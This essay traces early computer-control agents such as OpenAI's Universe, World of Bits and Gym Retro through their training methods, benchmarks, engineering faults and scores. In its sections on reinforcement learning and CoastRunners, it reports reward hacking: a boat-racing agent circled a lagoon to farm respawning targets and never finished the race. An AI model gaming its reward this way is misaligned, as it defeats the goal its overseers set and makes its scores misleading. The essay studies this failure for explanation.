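# Why early computer-control agents failed, and what their return tells forecasters

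## What a computer-control agent is and how one is trained

A computer-control agent is a program that operates a computer through the interface made for people, taking in the image on the screen and sending back keystrokes and mouse actions. Companies now call this ability "computer use". In 2016 and 2017, researchers at OpenAI and Stanford tried to train general computer-control agents. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was a platform for training and testing them on games, websites and other software, and *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to tasks on the web. The researchers abandoned both attempts. Work on general agents resumed in 2024 with agents built on language models, which are neural networks first trained to predict enormous amounts of text. By 2026 the best of these agents had passed the human score on OSWorld, the standard desktop benchmark.

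### One cycle of the loop

A user might ask an agent to book the cheapest one-way flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 14 March. The agent acts in an environment, which consists of the software it operates and the rule that scores it. In this example, the software is a browser open at a travel site, and the rule is a small program that checks whether the agent booked the correct flight.

The environment sends the agent a picture of the screen as a grid of coloured dots, 1,024 by 768 in Universe. The agent responds with an action, such as a left click 412 dots across and 305 down, inside the box marked "From". The environment carries out the click and sends a new picture, which differs from the last only by a cursor in the box. The agent types "Lisbon". A list of airports drops down and hides the date field, so the agent has to pick an airport before it can go on. The cycle repeats through the destination,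 the calendar and the search results until the agent stops or runs out of steps. The scoring rule gives a reward only at the end, typically 1 for the right flight and 0 for anything else.

Universe included a similar task. The agent received the details of a flight and had to use a site's search form. It worked on cached copies of the pages so that it wouldn't flood the real sites or book real seats.

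The list of possible actions is short. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) can click, drag, hold and release a mouse button, press key combinations, type a string, scroll, wait, and request a new screenshot. It gives positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which the surrounding software rescales to the real screen. Universe agents sent the same kinds of events but at the speed of a video game, with up to 60 pictures a second. Today's agents work in turns and reason before they act, which the early ones did not do, but the rest of the loop has hardly changed. In OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), for example, the model writes out its reasoning about the current and earlier screenshots before each action.

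An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes by the benchmark's own check. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 short tasks built around the controls of modern web pages. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent must set two filters on the table of invoices and press that table's Apply button. The checker examines only the final state, so the agent fails if it sets the correct filters but never applies them, or if it filters the wrong table. Long tasks are hard to complete when partial work earns no credit. Guan and colleagues point out that an agent with 80% reliability on each of five steps has only about a 33% chance of finishing, if the steps are independent.

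Agents are usually compared with a human baseline, which is the success rate (or, in games, the score) of people tested on the same benchmark. The baseline depends on who was tested and how the test ran. Universe's version of the arcade game Pong ran at four times normal speed, and people scored −11 on a scale from −21 to 21, while OpenAI's agent scored +17. The gap reflects the game's speed as much as the agent's skill. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, found that people improved with practice on a set of small web tasks. On one task with moving objects, participants hardly ever succeeded, most likely because of network lag.

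### Why the screen, the keyboard and the mouse

A program can book a flight without using a screen if the airline publishes a programming interface that other software can call. Many programs have no such interface, and those that do all differ, but the screen, keyboard and mouse are the same everywhere. In 2016 OpenAI listed applications ranging from computer games and the command line to photo editing, spreadsheets and building design, all reachable through a remote-desktop connection that needed no access to the program's internals. In 2025 the company gave much the same reason for its new agent, calling screen, mouse and keyboard a "universal interface".

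People also already know how to use this interface, which makes demonstrations easy to collect. A demonstration records what was on the screen and what a person did while completing a task. In Universe, saving the remote-desktop traffic was enough to make one. Because people and agents use the same controls, their scores are at least roughly comparable.

An agent that sees only a picture of the screen has to find everything in it. On web pages, an agent can instead use the DOM, or Document Object Model, a structured list of the page's elements that every browser keeps. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark on Salesforce's business software, shows such a list as numbered lines of text, where item 2 is a search box and item 9 is a button with three notifications. The list removes much of the work of grounding, which means finding the place on the screen that a description such as "the Submit button"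 refers to.

Early agents relied heavily on the DOM. When Humphreys and colleagues removed it from their agent's input and left only the pixels, performance fell by 75%. Removing the pixels instead did much less harm. This result somewhat overstates the DOM's usefulness, because the DOM of the simple test pages listed even drawn shapes and lines, which ordinary software does not do reliably. Desktop programs have a rough counterpart in the accessibility tree, a text description of the interface. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main experiments because these trees can be incomplete or missing.

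How much an agent still benefits from the accessibility tree depends on the model. Guan and colleagues ran the same tasks with a screenshot plus the tree, where the agent named its target by number, and with the screenshot only, where it had to give coordinates. Without the tree, GPT-5 mini fell from 83.1% to 48.9%, while the stronger GPT-5.4 went from 81.5% to 83.8%, so the tree no longer helped that model. Some purely physical skills still lag behind, and the agents tested averaged below 60% on sliders, drag-and-drop lists and movable dividers, which people handle in one or two steps.

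There is a similar choice for the agent's output. It can use a mouse and keyboard, or it can issue ready-made commands such as "click element 14" or "write this text into element 6". Ready-made commands leave far fewer options to search through. The agent of Humphreys and colleagues, by comparison, had to choose among 2,601 cursor positions (a 51 by 51 grid) every time it moved the mouse. But an agent limited to ready-made commands cannot drag, highlight text or click a particular spot in a drawing, and it can press buttons that are not visible. In the same group's tests, an agent that used such commands did worse than one with a mouse and keyboard, though the comparison was not quite fair because the human recordings suited the mouse.

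Studies on these web tasks also commonly simplified typing by giving the agent a menu of the exact strings it would need, because learning to compose text from rare rewards is a hard search problem. When Humphreys and colleagues removed the menu, their agent highlighted the words in the instruction and dragged them into the box, a method it had learned from the recordings.

### Reinforcement learning, behavioural cloning and pretraining

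Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to reward become more likely. The agent begins with more or less random actions. After many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. The method needs a reward for every task and a huge number of attempts; in 2016 OpenAI described agents that "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". It fails when the reward is sparse, meaning so rare that most attempts give the algorithm nothing to learn from. In the flight task, every term in the sum is zero unless the agent ends on the right ticket, and random clicking will practically never find it. The method also fails when the reward measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions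 in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in Universe that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent circled in a lagoon, kept hitting the same three targets, caught fire, and beat the average human score by 20% without finishing the race. On a real desktop there may be no reward at all. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that a reliable signal of completion is rarely available there.

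Behavioural cloning trains an agent to copy the actions in demonstrations. The algorithm shows the network a recorded screen, compares the action the network picks with what the person did, and corrects the network. This needs no reward, and the agent skips the phase of acting at random. OpenAI found that some browser tasks in Universe were too hard to explore by reinforcement learning but could be solved by cloning. However, cloning needs recordings, which take people time to make, and the agent can only be as good as those recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that even perfect imitation reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes.

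A worse problem grows with the length of the task. Say the agent opens the wrong calendar and sets a return date before the departure, and a warning appears. No demonstrator made that mistake, so no recording shows the warning. With nothing to copy, the agent may well do something odd, which takes it to a screen even less like the recorded ones. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how such mistakes can compound. Suppose a task has T steps and the agent errs with probability ε on screens like the demonstrator's. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be Tε. But a mistake at any step can spoil all the steps after it, up to T of them, so the expected total can reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

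This is a worst case, though some problems reach it. Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which the agent acts, the expert says what to do on the screens the agent reached, those answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. If the expert could recover from such screens within a few steps, mistakes under this method grow only in proportion to T. However, the method requires the expert to remain available during training.

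Pretraining has not solved the problem. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) examined failed attempts by current agents and found that the failures were concentrated in the early steps. The agents declared the task done too soon, repeated an action that had no effect, looked for menus that did not exist, or opened the wrong dialog. Adding successful recoveries from the agents' own early missteps to the training data raised three models' success rates from the low 30s to over 50% on a version of OSWorld. This is fairly direct evidence that a lack of recovery examples had been holding the models back.

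Pretraining is a large stage of training on general data, such as text, images or video, that comes before any training on the task itself. It needs a great deal of data but no rewards or demonstrations. An agent that starts from a pretrained model already has some idea what "one-way" means, and has probably seen many descriptions and pictures of calendars. The agent of Humphreys and colleagues was not pretrained. It had a vocabulary of 370 words, with some spare slots for others, and had to learn what they meant from the tasks and the recordings. Pretraining gives an agent too little practice with the particular program it has to use. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its agent struggled with interfaces it had seldom seen in training and resorted to a lot of trial and error. The search for menus that do not exist looks like a related fault, in which the agent relies on general knowledge of software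 instead of looking at the screen.

Developers combine these methods. In 2016, OpenAI advised cloning human demonstrations first, to give the agent sensible habits, and then switching to reinforcement learning. Many recent systems follow the same order but start from a pretrained model. The number of demonstrations and the amount of computing power also grew enormously in those years, so it is unclear whether pretraining made the difference.

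### The field in 2016

Reinforcement learning had done very well over the previous two years. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to play 49 Atari games. The agents all used the same network design and settings, and received only the pixels and the score. They scored above 75% on 29 of the games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of a professional games tester. Then AlphaGo, another DeepMind system that used reinforcement learning, beat a world champion at Go.

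A general computer agent then looked like the next step. The Atari agents already turned pixels into actions, and controlling a desktop seemed to be the same task with a bigger screen and more buttons. MIT Technology Review listed online forms, e-mail and spreadsheets among the tasks that agents might learn in Universe. It also reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, hoped agents would learn many different tasks and apply what they learned from one to another.

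Agents of the time could not apply what they had learned in one task to another. OpenAI pointed out that nobody could explain the rules of a different board game to AlphaGo and expect it to play. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, described a similar failure in networks that had learned to find their way through a maze. "If you change the colour of the maze, the system is completely lost," he said in Scientific American's *Tech Giants Open Virtual Worlds to Bevy of AI Programs*. OpenAI intended Universe to solve this problem by giving agents a great variety of experience.

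The Atari agents did well in games that gave points often, but got nowhere in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all. Booking a flight is more like Montezuma's Revenge than Pong. It also differs from both games because it starts with a written instruction that changes each time, whereas an Atari game has one fixed goal that the agent never has to read.

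Agents with essentially the same inputs and outputs now do much of what OpenAI hoped for in 2016. What was missing then, and what can we predict from that about autonomous agents that do not work yet?

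## OpenAI's Universe, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI released Universe, a free software library, on 5 December 2016. It had over 1,000 environments, including Flash games (small games that ran in a web browser), Atari games and 80 browser tasks. The browser tasks ranged from clicking a button to replying to a contact in a mock e-mail program. OpenAI wanted to develop a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, and said this would be "a major step towards general intelligence".

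OpenAI modelled Universe on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li's group had deliberately made almost impossible for the image-recognition programs of the time. Error rates on ImageNet fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, and OpenAI hoped that researchers would make similar progress on Universe. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) that an agent which did well across a rich enough set of tasks would have to have learned "something general". Clark (2016), in *Import AI*, a newsletter by a member of the Universe team, described environments and computing power, rather than static datasets, as AI's new strategic battleground. He reasoned that static datasets were enough to train classifiers but that agents also need an environment to act in.

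Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement learning specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, was excited by the release but doubted that it would lead to general AI. Agents that learn by trial and error make many mistakes, and she pointed out that nobody would let one practise on a million schoolchildren. In its launch report, Wired called the goal "ridiculously ambitious" and expected any success to be very far off.

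### From a program to an environment

OpenAI's instructions for new users start with Dusk Drive, a Flash racing game. OpenAI had packed the game into a Docker container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any suitable machine. When a researcher starts the environment, a control program in the container opens Chrome, loads the game and clicks through its menus.

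The container communicates with the agent through two channels. One is VNC (Virtual Network Computing), a standard system for viewing and operating a computer remotely, which sends out the screen image and takes in key presses and mouse movements. The other carries the reward, technical information and commands such as which game to load. On the agent's side, a small client program keeps the latest screen image, queues the rewards and forwards the agent's actions. The agent's own code only has to repeat one call, which takes a list of events (such as "press the up arrow") and returns a screen image, a reward and a signal for whether the game has ended.

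OpenAI wanted one program to run 20 environments at 60 frames a second. At 1,024 by 768 pixels and three bytes per pixel, that is nearly 3 gigabytes of data a second. OpenAI wrote a faster VNC client that updated its copy of each screen piece by piece. With this client, it ran dozens of environments at 60 frames a second with a delay of about a tenth of a second.

The reward was harder to obtain. An Atari emulator, a program that imitates the old console, keeps the score at a known place in memory, but every Flash game stores its score differently. Many games show the score on the screen, so OpenAI built a neural network to read the digits. Ordinary text-recognition software had struggled with odd fonts, moving backgrounds and objects passing in front of the number. The control program read the score from its own copy of the screen and sent it to the agent.

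Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games in Universe had a reward at launch. The other 900 were useful mainly for recording demonstrations or for training with methods that need no reward.

### Early results and unkept promises

OpenAI's agents did learn to play some games, including Pong and several racing games. In slither.io, an online game in which snakes try not to run into each other, an agent averaged 1,000 points after six days of training, with a best score of 9,300. Rafal Jozefowicz, an OpenAI researcher with five hours of practice, averaged about 1,400 with a best of 7,050, according to XinReality's wiki page on Universe.

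The agent that OpenAI released with Universe, *universe-starter-agent* (2016), used only a small part of the interface, though. Its code, in the file *envs.py*, shrinks a Flash game to a grey image of 200 by 128 pixels, gives the agent no mouse, and normally lets it press one of five keys or none. OpenAI warned that it had tuned the agent for Pong and could not guarantee that it would work well elsewhere. The project's purpose was to build agents that could carry what they learned from one environment to another, but none of the results in the launch post showed an agent doing this.

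OpenAI had also promised to release a benchmark for this kind of transfer and tools for adding new environments "in upcoming weeks". It was compiling a large public dataset of human demonstrations and intended to publish the containers' source code. It had permission to use many commercial programs, including Portal, Mirror's Edge and the mathematics program Mathematica.

The tools and the demonstrations never came out, according to the XinReality page. When OpenAI retired Universe, its documentation still described the containers' source code as a future release. Grand Theft Auto V did become available in Universe in January 2017. The Register's *Build your very own self-driving AI* (2017) reported that Craig Quiter, who worked at the self-driving truck company Otto, maintained the game's connection to Universe, and that the connection came with a trained driving agent. Users had to supply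 their own copy of the game.

### Three faults and what they do to learning

OpenAI gave up on Universe after sixteen months. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (5 April 2018) introduced a successor and explained why the company hadn't been able to get good results with Universe. The environments ran asynchronously, could only run in real time, and were often unreliable because they detected the state of the game from the screen.

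"Asynchronously" means that the game keeps running while the agent chooses an action. *AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021), which describes a similar DeepMind platform for Android phones, contrasts this with the usual lockstep arrangement, in which the environment sends a picture and pauses until the agent acts, so the agent's speed doesn't matter. In a running game, a slow agent acts on a screen that has already changed, and on a phone an unexpected delay can turn a tap into a long press.

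A Universe agent running over the public internet took about 150 milliseconds to react: 110 for the frame to arrive, 10 to choose an action and 30 for the action to take effect. At 60 frames a second, the game had moved on by nine frames. The delay also interfered with learning. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that what happens next depends only on the current screen and the action just chosen, so they credit that action with the reward that follows. With a delay, the outcome also depends on earlier key presses that have not yet taken effect. An agent could learn to aim ahead if the delay were constant, but Universe's delays fluctuated, so the same key on the same screen could lead to a hit one time and a miss the next.

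The starter agent learned Pong in under two hours when it and the game ran close together in the cloud, but had difficulty when only the game ran there, which added delay. Delay can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI put the average human reaction time at about 250 milliseconds, well above the agent's. People presumably cope because they already know how a ball moves.

This fault hardly matters for much office work, because a half-completed form doesn't change while the agent thinks. It still matters in games. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) includes a live mode and, for today's agents, a paused mode in which the clock stops on the last image until the agent acts.

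Running only in real time limits how much an agent can practise. At 12 steps a second, an agent needs about 23 hours to take a million steps, which is a modest amount of training. A faster processor won't help, because the game runs at a fixed speed. The starter agent played Flash games at 5 steps a second, so a million steps would take it about 56 hours. An emulator can compute the next picture as soon as the agent has acted, so it can run much faster than the original console.

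OpenAI could get around the limit by running many copies of a game. In slither.io it generally ran 32 at once, each at 5 steps a second, so a million steps took under two hours. But every copy needed its own running game and its own video stream. On Neon Race, another Flash racing game, 16 copies took an hour or two to reach 80% of the top score and about 12 hours to reach all of it. If all 16 ran throughout, that was a combined eight days of play for one simple game. *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (2016), a paper from outside OpenAI, mentions Universe's lower frame rate and longer training times as drawbacks of the VNC link.

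Developers still face this problem. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains phone agents on a fleet of Android devices in the cloud, names interaction with the environment as the main bottleneck in training, ahead of running the model. *MintAct* (2026) describes a further difficulty with adding copies of the environment. If every copy waits for the slowest, expensive processors sit idle, and if none waits, the fastest environments supply most of the training data. Both systems collect experience from many machines running at different speeds. Slow environments therefore hindered learning in 2016 but did not make it impossible.

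Errors in reading the game's state off the screen corrupt the reward. If an explosion hides the first digit of a score of 1,100, the program reading the score sees 100, then 1,100 again when the smoke clears. If the reward is the increase in the score, the agent earns 1,000 points for whatever key it was pressing, and the algorithm makes that key press more likely. A single error of this kind can outweigh hundreds of real rewards. Mistaking a menu for the end of a game does similar damage because it cuts off the sequence of events the agent was supposed to learn from.

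### CoastRunners

A score can be the wrong reward even when the agent reads it perfectly. The boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon was playing CoastRunners, one of the games in Universe, and OpenAI described the case in December 2016, about two weeks after the launch. The company had included CoastRunners in an internal set of racing games, assuming that a high score meant a good race. However, the targets in the lagoon reappeared after each hit, and the agent timed its circles to catch them as they did. This earned more points than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so further training would only have strengthened the habit.

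DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which rewards progress along the way to make the final goal easier to learn. Some shaping rewards leave the best strategy unchanged. One kind assigns each position s on the course a value Φ(s), such as its closeness to the finish, and rewards a move from s to s′ with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount from the formula for reinforcement learning. In the discounted sum of these rewards over a run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only a term for the start and one for the end, so driving in circles earns nothing extra. The targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap, which changed the best strategy.

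OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from demonstrations or from people's ratings of its attempts instead. Demonstrations would help because nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race. OpenAI also hoped that an agent trained on many similar games might infer a common-sense goal for a new one. But it warned that if those games gave only a small penalty for leaving the road, the agent might treat leaving the road as a minor matter where the stakes were far higher.

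The CoastRunners example has outlasted Universe. Laidlaw (2025) opened his talk on agents that exploit their reward, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, with the boat race and joked that he could hardly leave it out.

### Gym Retro and the Sonic contest

Universe's successor, Gym Retro, ran old console games in emulators. It started with 30 Sega and 62 Atari games, and OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) announced over 1,000 games in May. The game paused until the agent acted, the emulator did not have to run in real time, and the platform read scores and positions from the console's memory. This removed all three faults that OpenAI had named. If those faults had been the main obstacle, agents should now have been able to transfer skills between tasks.

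Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, tested this on transfer between levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games, a much easier version of the original goal. They set aside 11 of 58 levels for testing. The test levels mostly had familiar scenery and objects in new layouts. Moving right earned up to 9,000 points, and finishing quickly earned up to 1,000 more. An agent could play each test level for a million steps, about 18 hours of game time. Its score was the average over all its attempts, so slow learning lowered it. Four people practiced for two hours on the other levels and played each test level for one hour.

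| Player | Practice on the other levels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 1,489 |
| JERK | none | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | none | 2,749 |
| Rainbow | yes | 2,969 |
| PPO | yes | 3,128 |
| People | two hours | 7,438 |

PPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and Rainbow is an improved version of the method behind DeepMind's Atari agents. Training PPO on the other levels first, a small-scale form of pretraining, slightly more than doubled its score (OpenAI wrote "nearly doubled" in its announcement). That was still only 42% of the human score and 14% higher than Rainbow's score without pretraining. JERK is a short script that takes no input from the screen. It runs right, jumps at random, backs up when stuck and repeats whatever worked best. It scored higher than PPO did without pretraining.

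The averages don't show how much results varied between levels. On one level of Green Hill Zone, pretrained PPO scored 8,769 and people scored 8,166. On a level of Hydrocity Zone, it scored 1,250 and people scored 7,146. Pretraining seems to have hurt on a level of Star Light Zone, where PPO scored 2,134 without it and 1,445 with it, although results there varied a lot between runs. After about 50 million steps of training, or 39 days of play, further improvement on the training levels no longer raised scores on the test levels.

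OpenAI also ran a public contest, for which 923 teams registered and 229 submitted entries. The winning entry scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000 on 11 newly made levels, according to OpenAI's *Retro Contest: Results* (2018). OpenAI's pretrained PPO scored 4,070 on the same levels. The winners, a team from Alibaba and Nanjing University, had added colour pictures, more button combinations and a bonus for reaching new places to that method. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced a later set of OpenAI test games, concluded that agents had struggled to generalise from so few levels and that progress had been hard to measure.

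The engineering faults were real, but removing them did not produce an agent that transferred its skills well even between levels of one game.

### What the retreat to games gave up

With Gym Retro, OpenAI delivered much of what it had promised for Universe, including a transfer benchmark, a tool for adding new games and a set of human recordings, but only for console games. Adding a game requires finding where the console's memory holds the score. That is feasible for a Sega cartridge, but an airline's website keeps most of its data on servers that the researcher can't inspect. OpenAI had gained speed and a dependable reward by giving up the idea that an agent could learn to use any program without access to its internals.

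The tasks also became much narrower. Sonic needs only eight button combinations, and the goal is always to reach the right end of the level. The agent gets no written instructions, so success would not have shown whether it could understand a request to book a flight.

Such games also suited the algorithms of the day, which were good at fast reactions but, OpenAI found, still struggled with sparse rewards and with planning more than a few seconds ahead. The CoastRunners problem recurred in some of the new games, with characters circling endlessly to collect points, because reading a score from memory doesn't make it a better goal.

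OpenAI probably would not have got much further by staying with real software. DeepMind's AndroidEnv kept the real-time setting and a general touchscreen interface, but could take its rewards from signals inside the apps. Toyama and colleagues tested standard agents on six games, with 128 copies running in parallel, and simplified the screen to a grid of 54 cells for some agents. Almost all the agents learned a simple catching game, but none did anything useful in Blockinger, a Tetris-like game with sparse rewards and more complicated gestures. Staying with real software would at least have kept written instructions and ordinary web pages in the experiments. That work continued separately in World of Bits, which grew out of Universe's browser tasks.

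## World of Bits, the 2017 attempt at web tasks

Shi and colleagues at Stanford and OpenAI built World of Bits on top of Universe and presented it at a machine-learning conference in August 2017. As in Universe, agents saw screen images and used a mouse and keyboard, and the pages ran in real time.

Shi and colleagues thought that games had helped reinforcement learning a great deal but were too artificial. Researchers in computer vision and language work with photographs and texts that people made for their own reasons, and the web is full of such material. But a live website is hard to experiment on, because it has no rule for scoring an agent and may change before anyone can repeat the test. The group made three sets of tasks that deal with these problems in different ways, and the more realistic sets were harder to control.

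### Three sets of tasks

MiniWoB consists of 100 small web pages that the researchers wrote themselves. Each page measures 160 by 210 pixels and shows a short instruction, and the details usually change with every attempt. The Farama Foundation, the non-profit organisation that now maintains the pages, describes each one in its *Environments List*. Some only require the agent to press a button or close a dialog box, while others require it to find the centre of a circle, drag numbers into order, forward an e-mail, win at tic-tac-toe or delete a file from a command line. OpenAI published 80 of the pages and kept others as a hidden test, including one for ordering food from a menu and one for adding an event to a calendar.

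A small program in each page calculates the reward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward* page, the reward is zero until the attempt ends, then ranges from −1 to 1. Some pages give partial credit, and under the original rule a positive reward shrinks over time. In an example from the foundation's *Basic Usage* guide, a correct click after two seconds earns about 0.8, which implies a limit of about ten seconds. At 12 actions a second, an agent has time for about 120 actions on such a page.

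In FormWoB, the agent fills in the flight-search forms of four airlines. Shi and colleagues recorded the traffic between a browser and each airline's site and replayed it, so the agent saw the real page without contacting the airline. The instruction lists the items to enter, such as "Departure City: New York", a second city and the dates. In the version the Farama Foundation distributes, the agent scores −1 if it leaves a required field empty or leaves the page. Otherwise, its score is the fraction of listed items it entered correctly.

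A recording holds replies only to the requests that somebody made while recording, so an unexpected click may lead nowhere, and Shi and colleagues called the result an approximation of the site. Tasks can also go out of date. Liu, Guu and colleagues, including Shi and another World of Bits researcher, Percy Liang, rebuilt the Alaska Airlines form for a follow-up study, *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018). They fixed the page's date at 1 March 2017. Otherwise the calendar would presumably have stopped offering the days in the instructions once they had passed.

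QAWoB comes closest to what people do on the web. Crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online, wrote questions that a person could answer on a real website, and workers also recorded how to find the answers with keyboard and mouse. This produced 521 templates, which are questions with gaps to fill in. An invented example is "How long is the drive from [city] to [city]?", which becomes a new question with each pair of cities. The method gave the researchers far more variety than they could have written themselves, and they could check an agent's answers against the workers' answers.

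### The network and its help with language

The agent was a small convolutional network. Like DeepMind's Atari agents, such a network scans a picture for simple patterns, such as edges and corners, and combines them into larger shapes. At each step, the agent chose a mouse or keyboard action and a mouse position on a 20-by-20 grid, whose cells are 8 pixels wide on a MiniWoB page.

Shi and colleagues trained the agent first by behavioural cloning on about 17 hours of demonstrations, then by reinforcement learning. The demonstrations covered 100 pages, or about ten minutes per page. Liu and colleagues put the number of demonstrations at roughly 200 per page, so the average demonstration lasted about three seconds.

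The network had to interpret very little language, because the researchers did much of that work by hand. On a login task, for example, the agent received "kim" already labelled as the username and "q7x" as the password, whereas a person would have to pick them out of a sentence.

Typing was similar. The agent had special keys that each typed the next letter of a slot, so it could enter "kim" by pressing the username key three times, without knowing how to spell it.

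To help the agent find things on the page, the software compared the instruction with the text in the DOM and gave the network the locations of any matching words. Liu and colleagues describe these inputs as filters that respond to page text overlapping with the goal. If the instruction named a button marked "Submit", the network could learn to click wherever the match appeared, without being able to read the word or understand it.

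The agent still had to learn which slot belonged in which box, in what order to act and when to stop. The aids could help only where the instruction and the page used the same words. An instruction might give a date as "03/14/2017" while the calendar shows "March" at the top and a "14" among thirty other numbers, or use "New York" where the site lists "JFK". MiniWoB has few such mismatches because the same people wrote the instructions and the pages. Liu and colleagues later tested such mismatches by adding a page where the instruction used synonyms of the labels.

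The aids make the 2017 results look better than the agent's understanding of language would justify. They also make its failures stronger evidence of its limits, since the researchers had already made the tasks much easier.

### Scores on the small pages

Shi and colleagues reported success on MiniWoB as a percentage of the human success rate. Random actions scored 20.8%, behavioural cloning scored 24.8%, and cloning followed by reinforcement learning scored 34.8%.

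The fully trained agent scored 34.8% of human performance, but random actions alone scored 20.8%. Training therefore closed 14 of the 79.2 points between random actions and human performance, or about 18% of the gap. Cloning accounted for four of those points and reinforcement learning for the other ten.

The researchers counted a page as solved if the agent succeeded at least half as often as people did, which was a low bar. On one page, the agent must press button ONE and not button TWO. People almost always get this right, so an agent that is right half the time counts as having solved it. An agent that clicks at random until it hits one of the buttons will be right about half the time without reading the instruction.

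The average also combines very different results for different kinds of task. The trained agent reached only 7.8% of the human rate on tasks that needed both mouse and keyboard, and 4.3% on compound tasks, which combine several kinds of action. Office work consists largely of tasks like these.

Humphreys and colleagues compiled the 2017 agent's scores for each page, which run from 0 to 1, and estimated some from charts. Several pages come in pairs that use the same control, but the harder page in each pair also requires the agent to find or read something.

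| Simpler page | Score | Harder page with the same control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a dialog box | 1.00 | Press a particular button in it | 0.53 |
| Expand a collapsed section | 0.98 | Find a link hidden in such sections | 0.11 |
| Click a tab | 0.97 | Find a link inside one of the tabs | 0.08 |
| Scroll text up or down | 0.96 | Scroll, then type the last word | 0.00 |

The agent could work the controls but could not use them to look for something. In three of the four pairs, its score fell by more than 0.8 when the page required searching, although the widget stayed the same. It scored 0.00 on logging in, using a search engine, reading a table and booking a flight on a mock page.

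The agent did much better on pages that needed visual judgment and little reading. It scored 0.98 on finding the centre of a circle, 0.92 on dragging shapes into a box and 0.80 on bisecting an angle. Some MiniWoB pages give partial credit for close answers, which probably helped. An agent earns more the closer it clicks to the centre of a circle, so almost every attempt gives it some idea of how to improve. On a login page, a nearly correct password earns nothing, so the agent can't tell that it was close.

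Shi and colleagues described their results as adequate but wrote that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities* quoted that assessment years later, after OpenAI had returned to the idea under the codename "World of Bits 2".

### How rare a reward can be

A rough calculation shows why the longer tasks went so badly. Take a simplified agent with no keyboard that can do three things with the mouse at each of the 400 grid positions. It has 1,200 actions to choose from at every step. If the right target covers 4 of them, a random choice is correct with probability 4/1,200, or 1 in 300. A task that takes three correct steps in a row then succeeds by chance with probability

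p = (1/300)³ = 1/27,000,000.

The agent can try many times, of course. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The agent has a 3.6% chance of succeeding at least once in a million tries, a 31% chance in ten million and a 63% chance in 27 million. It reaches an even chance after about 18.7 million tries, which would take 54 days on one copy of the page at 12 actions a second, with no time lost between tries. Running 32 copies at once would cut this to under two days, so brute force is feasible for a three-step task. But each further step multiplies the number of tries needed by 300. For a four-step task, reaching an even chance on one copy would take about 59 years.

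Even a first success changes the agent only slightly, and the agent may then go millions of tries before it succeeds again. It needs a steady supply of successes to learn from.

Liu and colleagues let their agent click directly on page elements, and a typical MiniWoB page has only 10 to 50 of them. With 50 elements and one correct choice at each step, an agent choosing at random gets three steps right once in 125,000 tries, 216 times as often as with the mouse grid.

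Random actions reached 20.8% of the human rate because many MiniWoB pages allow mistakes, while the calculation assumes that any wrong action ruins the try. A click on an empty part of the page usually does nothing, and the agent has time for about 120 actions. If it needs to hit only one target, covering 4 of the 1,200 actions, the same formula with p = 1/300 and n = 120 gives a 33% chance of success. If the target covers 40 actions, the chance is 98%. With three of the small targets in a fixed order, the chance is 1 in 27 million if any stray click ruins the try, but about 0.8% if stray clicks are harmless, which gives an agent about one success in 130 attempts to learn from.

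Typing is much less forgiving, because a stray letter stays in the box. To log in as "kim", the agent has to click the username box, press the username key exactly three times, click the password box, press the password key exactly three times and then click the login button. One extra key press spoils the attempt unless the agent deletes the extra letter. This is probably a large part of why the agent did so badly on pages that needed the keyboard, even with special keys that did the spelling.

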